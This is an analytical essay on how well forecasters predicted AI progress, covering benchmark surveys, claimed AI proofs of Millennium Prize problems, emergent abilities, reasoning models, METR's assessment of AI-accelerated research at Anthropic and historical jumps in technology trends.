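| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
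| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

The starting values predate o3. Across the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of the intervals contained the outcome, almost exactly the rate the respondents said to expect. (Epoch AI later raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% to 72.6%, and that row's interval figure may use the old value.) Only about a third of respondents gave intervals, and five outcomes from one unusual year can't establish that a group is calibrated. But the result is much better than one would expect from the olympiad question.

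On RE-Bench, forecasters' judgement was more accurate than a straight-line extrapolation would have been. The benchmark consists of seven open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and an expert's reference solution gets 1. Two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released four months apart in 2024, had scored 0.39 and 0.61. A straight line through those scores reaches nearly 1.4 by the end of 2025, well above both the median forecast and the outcome. The outcome is a little uncertain because it comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and other leading models might have scored higher.

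Whether the respondents' median forecast for OSWorld was above or below the trend depends on which curve is used. The best score was about 12% in April 2024 and 24.5% at the end of the year. Extended to the end of 2025, a straight line through those two points reaches 43%, an S-curve with a ceiling of 100% reaches 54%, and an exponential reaches 69%. The median forecast was 60%, and the actual score was 72.6%, just above all three curves. The benchmark's maintainers also changed most of the tasks in July 2025, so some of the gain may not reflect greater capability.

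On Cybench, people seem to have forecast below the trend. According to Epoch AI, some respondents argued only that the tasks were hard, without extending past results. Others thought that AI companies would avoid reporting high scores on a test of hacking. The survey materials also gave an outdated record of 35%. Binksmith and colleagues later discovered that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for o1. The median forecast implied a gain of 27 points. Adding that gain to the correct starting score gives 72%, so the outdated figure could explain about half of the 20-point miss.

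By contrast, the median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88%, seven points too high. Respondents gave plausible reasons for expecting a high score: software tasks suit reasoning models, companies train specifically for this benchmark, and scores usually rise quickly once they reach the steep part of an S-curve. When Epoch AI pooled its own tests of many models, 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model. For the median forecast to come true, a single model would have had to do slightly better than all of those models combined.

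Of the forecasts that were too low, the one for revenue was furthest off in relative terms, and the trend was too low as well. The survey materials gave the companies' annualised revenue (a month's revenue times twelve) as $4.7 billion, but that total used OpenAI's figure from August. The correct total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. OpenAI's revenue had multiplied by about 3.4 during 2024. The median forecast was almost exactly 3.4 times $4.7 billion, or $16 billion, so respondents as a group were close to the trend, whether or not many of them did this calculation. The same growth from the correct starting point gives about $22 billion, so the outdated figure accounts for roughly $6 billion of the $14 billion miss. The other $8 billion or so came from faster growth, since the companies' revenue multiplied by 4.8 in a year instead of 3.4.

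Respondents also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity, which it did, and a 30% chance that it would raise its rating for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Epoch AI counts the second question as a "yes" and attributes the low forecast to respondents' doubts that a language model could help non-experts. But in May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave that question unresolved because OpenAI had changed the definition of the category, so it is a weak example of a surprise.

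People's general views on AI were a poor guide to how accurate their forecasts were. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts and scored slightly worse, but the difference in scores could easily have been due to chance.

### Before and after o3

OpenAI announced o3 about three weeks after the survey opened, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it, which implies medians of roughly 11% and 51%. The best known score had risen by 22 points, and the median forecast by about 40.

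The later forecasts were too high partly because of the score they started from. People who answered after the announcement saw OpenAI's figure of 24% and expected a further gain of about 27 points. In Epoch AI's own tests, o3 scored no more than 18.7%. The final figure of 40.7% also came from Epoch AI, so the comparable gain was 22 points. About half of the 10-point error therefore came from accepting OpenAI's figure, and the rest from expecting too much progress afterwards. These shares are approximate because the published errors are round numbers.

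Mechanical extrapolation would have failed badly on both dates. Before o3, any curve fitted to the existing scores would have stayed near the bottom of the scale. After o3, a straight line through 2% and 24%, scores only weeks apart, would have reached 100% within months. Respondents' forecasts were much more accurate than either extrapolation. They accepted most of the new level and expected another year of rapid but not extraordinary progress.

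One of Epoch AI's analysts made a larger error than the group. In May 2025 he expected the score to clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year, and he thought 75% would have been a reasonable forecast. He now believes he read too much into o3. He had also assumed that models would solve nearly all the easier problems before the harder ones, which they didn't.

The comparison is seriously flawed as an experiment because mostly different people answered before and after the announcement. Those who answered late may have been more optimistic to begin with. Binksmith and colleagues report that later forecasts were generally higher on other questions too. Higher forecasts would have been more accurate on Cybench and OSWorld but less accurate on SWE-bench Verified.

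### Hard programming problems

FRI's later project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), asks several hundred experts and superforecasters new questions every month. One question, open from 20 November to 20 December 2025, was about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Within weeks of the survey closing, GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the forecast for 2030, according to FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

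The miss looks smaller when counted in problems. A reader commented beneath the FRI article that the section had only 15 problems. When FRI posed the question, the four leading models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. The experts' 14% forecast for 2026 amounts to about two problems, about three fewer than the five GPT-5.2 solved. If the 15 problems are a random sample of hard problems, the 95% interval for GPT-5.2's true success rate runs from about 12% to 62%.

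Benchmark noise alone should raise a forecast of the record, though, because the question was about the best score by any model, and when many models take a short test, some will score above their true ability. Extrapolating the trend mechanically doesn't help here, because almost every model had scored zero and the best had scored one out of 15.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a later wave of the panel that included forecasts of METR's time horizon. Those forecasts should allow a better comparison of judgement with extrapolation, because METR's series covers several years and anyone can extend it.

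### Have forecasters overestimated real work?

The forecasts that turned out too low were mostly about tests. In November 2026, the technology writer Naam argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that forecasts based on those tests are much too high for actual work. Naam uses the 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes 80% of the time. On METR's tasks, this was about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Others have estimated the horizons of newer models from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points.

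OpenAI and Google have since published success rates on work that their own staff give to AI. Naam uses these figures to estimate an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI estimate includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. By his calculation, the ECI-based estimates are 33 times too long for OpenAI's work and 41 times too long for Google's. He calculates that *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast progress, is off by more than a hundredfold.

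A factor of 33 is about five doublings. At the doubling times of 89 and 131 days in METR's January table, real work would be about 15 to 22 months behind the benchmark. That delay would not refute the forecasts if the two horizons grew at the same rate. But Naam makes the stronger claim that the gap is widening, because he finds that the horizon for real work at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

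Some of the gap was predictable. METR's task lengths reflect the time a generally skilled programmer needs, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's figures reflect expert times, that alone could reduce the gap from a factor of 33 to between three and four. The evidence that the gap is widening is weaker, since it covers four months at one company. Staff may also hand over harder work as the models improve, which would keep the measured success rate low even if ability were rising quickly. Neither METR nor the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, appears to have published a direct reply, although Naam credits both with warning about the difference between benchmarks and real work.

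METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview was above the trend lines that people had drawn, and Naam's argument doesn't show that the benchmark trend failed. Forecasters may instead be wrong to treat a time horizon measured on tidy tasks as a horizon on ordinary work, and an allowance for jumps would make that error larger. A forecaster who cares about real work needs a separate estimate of how benchmark gains carry over to it. The revenue question is a reason not to assume that they always carry over slowly.

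### Two Millennium Prize Problems

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the solution to each of seven famous problems. People had solved one of them by 2025. Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, another. It received answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and about a thousand members of the public (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave less than 30%, and another quarter gave more than 81%.

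On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The Clay problem is whether smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, because in finite time the flow can develop a singularity, a point where the equations give infinite values. Clay states the problem in four versions, and the proof covers the two in which flow can break down, for a fluid under a smooth outside force. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), up to 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem simultaneously for about 88 hours.

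OpenAI published a written proof and a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each logical step. Outside mathematicians have not finished examining it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treated the problem as solved, but in late November HeadTopics' *Anthropic researcher says Claude AI produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* still described the proof as apparently correct but not yet fully vetted. There is also a dispute over credit with two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had spent nearly a year on closely related problems using AI tools from OpenAI and Anthropic.

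Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. It states that the function's zeros, apart from one simple family, all lie on a single line. Alpöge directed the search, and Anthropic's model Claude did much of the mathematics, taking on more of it towards the end. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, with only a four-page note in ordinary language.

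Independent checking has gone much further for this proof. On 21 November, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that the hypothesis was correctly stated and proved, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Such a formal check could go wrong if the code proves a slightly different statement or the checking program has a bug, so the verifiers compared the statement with Mathlib's standard version and ran several independently written checkers. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

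The Russian article *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) describes a few procedures that were still running on 22 November, including a repeat check of the whole proof with Lean's standard program. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, according to the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz. The proof is still long, and the mathematician James Maynard said in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human yet fully understands the argument. The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

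If either proof stands, AI has done what the panel's question described, because the question requires only substantial help from AI. A forecast of 60% then gets a log score of 0.51 and a Brier score of 0.16 (lower is better on both), which is respectable for a question this hard. The experts' lower-quartile forecast of 30% gets a log score of 1.20, and their upper-quartile forecast of 81% gets 0.21.

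The median expert's timing looks much worse. If her 60% came from the same chance every year until the end of 2040, that chance would be about 6% a year, and an expert who expected AI to keep improving would have put even less on the first year. OpenAI's announcement came one week before the first anniversary of the survey's close, so a 6% forecast for that first year gets a log score of about 2.8. A distant deadline can hide a large error about speed, because the forecast gets the same score whether the event comes fourteen years early or just in time.

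Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) has stricter conditions, requiring the AI to work alone and the result to be published in a peer-reviewed journal. Before the claims of 2026, its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035. The question is still open because neither proof has appeared in a journal and Alpöge guided the work on the Riemann hypothesis. On another Metaculus question, by the user isinlor (2020), forecasters had given a 38% chance that AI would solve the next Millennium problem.

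A forecast that simply extended the past record would have done far worse than the experts. People had solved one problem in 25 years and AI systems had solved none, which implies almost no chance of an AI solution by September 2026. The experts were right to give a much higher probability, but they still underestimated AI, as did people much closer to the technology. The Pioneer reports that OpenAI had its model try all six open problems at the start of that month. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher.

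## What could make capabilities jump?

Even OpenAI's researchers didn't expect the Navier–Stokes proof, but some jumps are easier to predict than others, depending on their cause. Apart from changes in the test itself, a jump could come from an all-or-nothing measure that hides gradual improvement, an abrupt change during training, a new method, or AI systems speeding up the research that produces their successors.

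### All-or-nothing tests

Suppose a task takes ten steps, a single mistake ruins it, and a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the other steps. The model's chance of completing the task is $p^{10}$.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If a model's error rate per step halves every year, from 40% to 20%, 10% and 5%, the model completes 0.6% of ten-step tasks in the first year and 60% in the fourth. A forecaster who sees only completed tasks will think that something changed abruptly in the second or third year, although the error rate fell steadily.

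This arithmetic is central to a dispute about "emergent abilities". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) could hardly add three-digit numbers, but accuracy rose sharply at 13 billion. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, models trained with about 10²² calculations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as many did much better.

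Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that apparent sudden jumps in ability often came from researchers' choice of metric. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics. One gives credit only when the whole answer matches exactly, and the other only when the model rates the correct option highest. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many edits would turn each answer into the correct one, the sudden rise became gradual. They also produced artificial "emergence" in image-recognition networks by choosing a harsh enough metric.

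They also found that on larger tests, small models that had seemed to score zero scored slightly above it. In the ten-step example, a model with 60% accuracy per step has a better-than-even chance of failing every problem on a 100-problem test. A test would need about 500 problems to have a 95% chance of recording at least one success. The hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, on which the expert panel underestimated progress, had 15 problems.

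Jumps that come from all-or-nothing scoring can still matter, because that score is often the one people care about. A program with one fatal bug doesn't run, and a proof with one false step is invalid. Schaeffer and colleagues also don't claim that real emergence is impossible. Their result is mostly useful to forecasters for choosing what to measure. A forecaster can track partial progress, extrapolate it, and then convert the forecast into a success rate.

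Before it finished training GPT-4, OpenAI recorded predictions of how often the model would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it based these predictions on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It extrapolated the average logarithm of the success rate, which changes more smoothly than the success rate itself. The predictions were mostly accurate, but OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, and surprises are most likely on problems that small models almost never solve.

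Partial progress can also be hard to turn into a forecast. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) examined multiple-choice tests, where a model passes a question if it gives the right option more probability than each wrong one. If the probability of the right option rises from 2% to 4% while that of the most likely wrong option falls from 5% to 3%, the model's answer flips from wrong to right, even though both changes are small. A forecaster therefore also has to predict the probabilities of the wrong options, which change less predictably with scale.

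The ten-step example also assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake. If a model with 80% accuracy per step learns to notice and fix half of its mistakes, its effective accuracy rises to 90%, and its success rate on the whole task rises from 11% to 35%. A forecaster who tracked only first-attempt accuracy on each step would miss this jump.

### Abrupt changes during training

Some abilities seem to begin abruptly even on smoother measures. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by training loss, the prediction error that training is meant to reduce, instead of by size. On MMLU and on school mathematics problems, the models performed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. At that loss, a model gives the correct next piece of text a probability of about 11% on a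 geometric average. The threshold remained when the researchers used continuous metrics, so the choice of metric can't fully explain it.

A loss threshold would be a useful warning sign, because developers can predict loss well from smaller training runs. However, finding the threshold requires at least one model that has already crossed it. The figure of 2.2 also depends on the text that Du and colleagues used and on how they divided it into pieces, so it doesn't apply to other companies' models.

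The clearest sudden changes occur in very small networks. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) describes networks trained on simple arithmetic puzzles. One network answered its training examples almost perfectly within a thousand steps but needed nearly a million to do well on new ones. Anyone who stopped watching after ten thousand steps would have concluded that it had only memorised the examples.

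*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) then described how one such network added numbers. The network turned addition into operations on waves, and the researchers could measure how much of this mechanism had formed. Their measures improved steadily long before the score on new examples rose. Someone who knew the mechanism could have predicted the jump, but the researchers found the mechanism by studying a network that had already made the jump. Nobody has comparable measures for most abilities of a large language model.

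Chance can also affect whether a capability appears to jump. A network starts training with random numbers determined by a random seed. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models many times with different seeds on tasks such as adding numbers longer than any in the training data. Some runs learned the general rule and others didn't, so scores fell into two clusters. As the models got larger, the chance of landing in the upper cluster changed gradually, but a researcher who trained only one model of each size could see a smooth rise or a sudden one, depending on the seeds.

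Suppose a successful training run produces a model that scores 90% on a test, an unsuccessful run produces one that scores 10%, and the chance of success is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% at four increasing model sizes. The average score rises steadily, from 18% to 34%, 58% and 82%. But a company that trains one model of each size will usually see a leap from 10% to 90% between one size and the next. Even with a perfect theory of training, forecasters could give only the odds of the leap occurring at each size. It is unclear how much this matters for the largest models, because companies rarely pay to train one twice, and a broad test averages over many abilities that need not appear together.

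The most direct attempt to predict emergence is *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, by Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024). They took models that did no better than guessing on a task and fine-tuned them, which means training them further on examples of it. With enough examples, models begin to succeed at a smaller scale than they otherwise would. They varied the number of examples, recorded the scale at which success began each time, and fitted a curve to the results. They then extended the curve back to almost no examples to predict the scale at which models would acquire the ability without fine-tuning.

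They tested this on four benchmarks that larger models had already learned, predicting from the smaller models alone. In some cases, they could tell whether a model trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability. Sarma and colleagues estimate that training compute grows by a factor of four to six a year, which would give nine to twelve months' warning. The real warning is probably shorter because algorithms improve too. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, which would reduce the warning to six or seven months.

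Six months is still much better than nothing. But fine-tuning needs examples of the task and access to the model, so outsiders can't use it on a company's private systems. It also works only for abilities that someone has thought to test, and it assumes that the next model will use much the same training method as the last.

### Training models to reason

That assumption failed in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1. Developers had previously improved language models mainly by training larger ones on more text. OpenAI added large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model tries to solve many problems step by step and a program checks its final answers. Training makes the model more likely to take the kinds of steps that led to correct answers. o1 also writes much more before it answers, so it uses more computation on each question.

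OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for American school students, and o1 solved 74%. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method similar to o1's in *DeepSeek-R1*. Its R1-Zero model went from 15.6% to 71.0% on the same contest during reinforcement learning, with no increase in the model's size.

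Extra computation at answer time helps partly because it allows more attempts. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is $1-0.9^{20}$, or 88%. The extra attempts help only if a person or program can identify a correct one, which is easier in mathematics and programming than in most other work. Longer reasoning also lets a model catch its own mistakes, which can sharply raise success on long tasks for the reason given earlier.

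By 2023, published research already gave reason to expect a large gain from better reasoning methods. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that examples of step-by-step working raised the score of Google's PaLM model on school mathematics problems from 18% to 57%. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed many such techniques. Most improved performance as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some as much as a twentyfold increase. But this research didn't show when a large gain would come, or that a single method would combine so many of these improvements.

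Epoch AI's estimate that progress on its index sped up by about 90% after April 2024 suggests that the effect lasted. To look for a trend break like this, an analyst fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint τ:

$$C(t)=a+b_1t+(b_2-b_1)\max(0,\,t-\tau).$$

*C* is the best capability score at time *t*, $b_1$ is the rate of progress before the break and $b_2$ is the rate after it. A computer tries different break times τ and keeps the one that gives the smallest errors. If $b_1$ and $b_2$ are equal, there was no break.

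A bent line always fits past data at least as well as a straight one, because a straight line is a special case of it. Choosing the date of the bend to fit the data best favors the bent line even more. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 1993) gives the stricter thresholds for statistical significance needed when the date is unknown. For a change in one parameter, the threshold is more than double the usual one.

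New data are a better test of the 2024 break, and they support it. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimates progress since September 2024 at 14 points a year, close to its earlier estimate of 15 and far above the previous rate of 8. If reasoning had produced only a one-off gain, progress would have fallen back to the old rate by then.

The faster rate may still be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* points out that if the speedup came from scaling up reinforcement learning, it can last only as long as companies can keep increasing the compute for that training, perhaps not much more than another year. After two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every seven, time horizons would be about ten times longer than the old trend implied, and progress would continue from that higher level. The temporary acceleration would therefore look like a jump to anyone who compared only its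 start and end.

### AI in AI research

Any acceleration that comes from AI could last longer, because better models might keep making research faster. The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026). METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training records and figures on computing power, and interviewed about 15 staff. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR did not test the unreleased models itself.

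METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Drawing on other evidence as well, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and its team was not unanimous.

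The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty. Brinsa notes that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty varies, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. The published benchmark data support a faster rate, but METR's confidence that the rate has doubled depends partly on evidence that outsiders cannot examine.

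METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, although Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that this figure is very uncertain. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. For now, AI mostly helps human researchers. One interviewee said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and now they try far more.

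Anthropic staff said in informal Slack polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average, roughly double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. In a separate survey earlier in the year (METR, 2026), respondents reported that AI tools made them three times faster at the median, but had raised the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times. METR staff reported the smallest gains in value, perhaps because they knew of research in which people had overestimated how much AI helped them.

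A twelvefold gain for individuals and a doubling for the company are not necessarily inconsistent. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the study, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Model capability depends on training compute and on better methods, so suppose that compute adds $g_c$ to its growth rate and methods add $g_s$. If overall progress doubles while compute grows as before, progress in methods must speed up by a factor of

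$$\frac{2(g_s+g_c)-g_c}{g_s}=2+\frac{g_c}{g_s}.$$

The required speed-up in discovering better methods is a factor of 3 if methods and compute contributed equally before, and 2.5 if methods contributed twice as much as compute. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, to allow for a smaller speed-up or a smaller share due to AI. She assumes that finding better methods depends equally on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments, so the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour. To speed up discovery by a factor of 2 to 3, AI would have to multiply labour by 4 to 9. She raises her estimate to about 10 because easy ideas run out sooner when research moves faster.

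The answer depends heavily on the weight given to labour. Raising its exponent from one half to 0.7 lowers the 4-to-9 range to roughly 2.7 to 4.8. Kwa (2026), writing at METR in July, estimated the labour gain from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In all of his models, the gain from coding agents was above 2 if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagreed with him. A gain of barely 2 would be less than Cotra's calculation requires, so the three estimates (Kwa's, Cotra's and the Slack polls) are too uncertain to confirm one another.

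### A jump, or a lasting change?

When Anthropic fitted a trend to its index in April 2026, after introducing Claude Mythos Preview, it was already hard to tell a jump from a trend break. With a breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, the estimated rate of progress rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the breakpoint one model later, at Claude Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of about 4.3. The second estimate depended so heavily on one very good model that it could reflect either a steeper trend or a single jump.

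As Zvi Mowshowitz explains, someone who looked only at the later public models could argue that capability had jumped with Mythos and then gone on rising at the old rate. METR added unreleased models, including three that Anthropic finished training between July and October. These rose further above the old trend, as expected if progress had sped up. After a single jump, they would have stayed a constant distance above it. Including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, the figure Anthropic had published with Claude Haiku 5.5, to 1.9.

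The evidence for a trend break is therefore fairly good, but there may also have been a jump. A reader, dprkay (2026), redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the data could be fitted by a jump at Mythos together with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. If Anthropic's rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a forecaster who corrects for Mythos once and then returns to the old rate will be 13 points too low after a year and 27 after two. With dprkay's slope, the error would grow by about 10 points a year.

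Unreleased models can also make outsiders see a jump when there wasn't one. Suppose a company's best internal model improves by a steady 2.4 points a month, and its public models are usually one month behind. The company then becomes more cautious and its public models fall five months behind, so outsiders see progress slow down. When the company returns to its usual schedule, four extra months of progress arrive at once, and the public record rises nearly 10 points more than in a usual month. METR largely avoided this problem by using the date on which most employees got access to each model.

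### Did AI cause the acceleration?

A doubling in the rate of progress isn't enough to identify its cause. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* suggests that Anthropic's acceleration may be the same one OpenAI had in 2024, arriving later. Separating Epoch AI's index by company shows that the 2024 break was mostly OpenAI's, with no acceleration at Anthropic that year. Anthropic's break came in late 2025 and was about the same size. The industry's best models aren't improving four times as fast as they were before 2024, as they should be if reasoning had doubled the rate of progress that year and AI assistance had doubled it again in 2025.

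METR's finding about training compute doesn't fully answer this serious objection, because a company can move compute from ordinary training to reinforcement learning without increasing the total any faster. METR accepts that other causes mattered in late 2025 but credits AI with keeping progress fast since then. Its reasons for this are redacted. OpenAI's staff also use AI heavily, so METR's explanation would be more convincing if OpenAI's progress had sped up a second time.

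The two explanations predict different rates of progress. If Anthropic was catching up in reasoning, its progress should stay near the present rate and eventually slow as the method stops producing gains. If AI's contribution to the work is the main cause, progress could speed up further, and Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation would reach superintelligence within a year. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it isn't confident about this because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study. A few more months at the present rate wouldn't show which explanation is right, because under Cotra's, AI must contribute more just to keep the rate steady as new ideas get harder to find.

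METR lists reasons why its estimate could be too high or too low. Anthropic's early progress may have been unusually slow, and if its normal rate was 20% higher, the acceleration would be about 1.6 instead of 1.9. The index also favours tasks with answers that a computer can check. Naam says he used little Anthropic data when he compared benchmarks with real work, because the company hasn't published as much detail as OpenAI. The estimate could also be too low, because some of the growth rates that METR examined had risen further in recent months and the index has sometimes understated gains in practical use.

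The redactions make all of this hard to check. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

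METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, although companies give it access to their models. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that some critics doubt METR's independence because it can do this work only while Anthropic cooperates. This dependence is a reason for caution, but METR did criticize Anthropic, saying that the company's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration. That report put the speed-up below a factor of 2, while Brinsa writes that a leading indicator in the private version implied 1.97.

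METR (2026) had anticipated the possibility of such an acceleration in May, when it criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. But METR's team did not expect to find a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR now considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by 15 July, almost four months before METR could say so publicly.

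## How often do jumps occur?

The cause of Anthropic's acceleration is still disputed, but a forecaster can estimate how often jumps occur by counting past ones, without knowing what caused them. AI has few long series of measurements, so the largest counts come from other technologies.

### A century of progress at once

AI Impacts began with about 90 suggested cases of sudden progress. Some came from social media and a public bounty, and others from image searches for abrupt-looking graphs. For each case it investigated, it looked for a measure with usable historical data, such as the weight of cotton that one person could clean in a day. It ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas, including bridge spans and chess programs, and left about 50 suggestions unfinished or unexamined.

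To estimate expected progress, the researchers chose a stretch of the trend before each new record and judged whether it looked linear or exponential. They then calculated the average rate of progress between the first and last points of that stretch. Their measure subtracts the years that passed, so a trend can stall for a century, catch up all at once and show no jump.

Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate. AI Impacts traced 88 such jumps to 63 events. Ten of these events each produced a jump of more than a century from a well-established trend. For the other 53, the jump was smaller or the earlier trend was too unclear to make it surprising.

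| Event | Measure | Size in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
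| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge span | over 100 |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon | about 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

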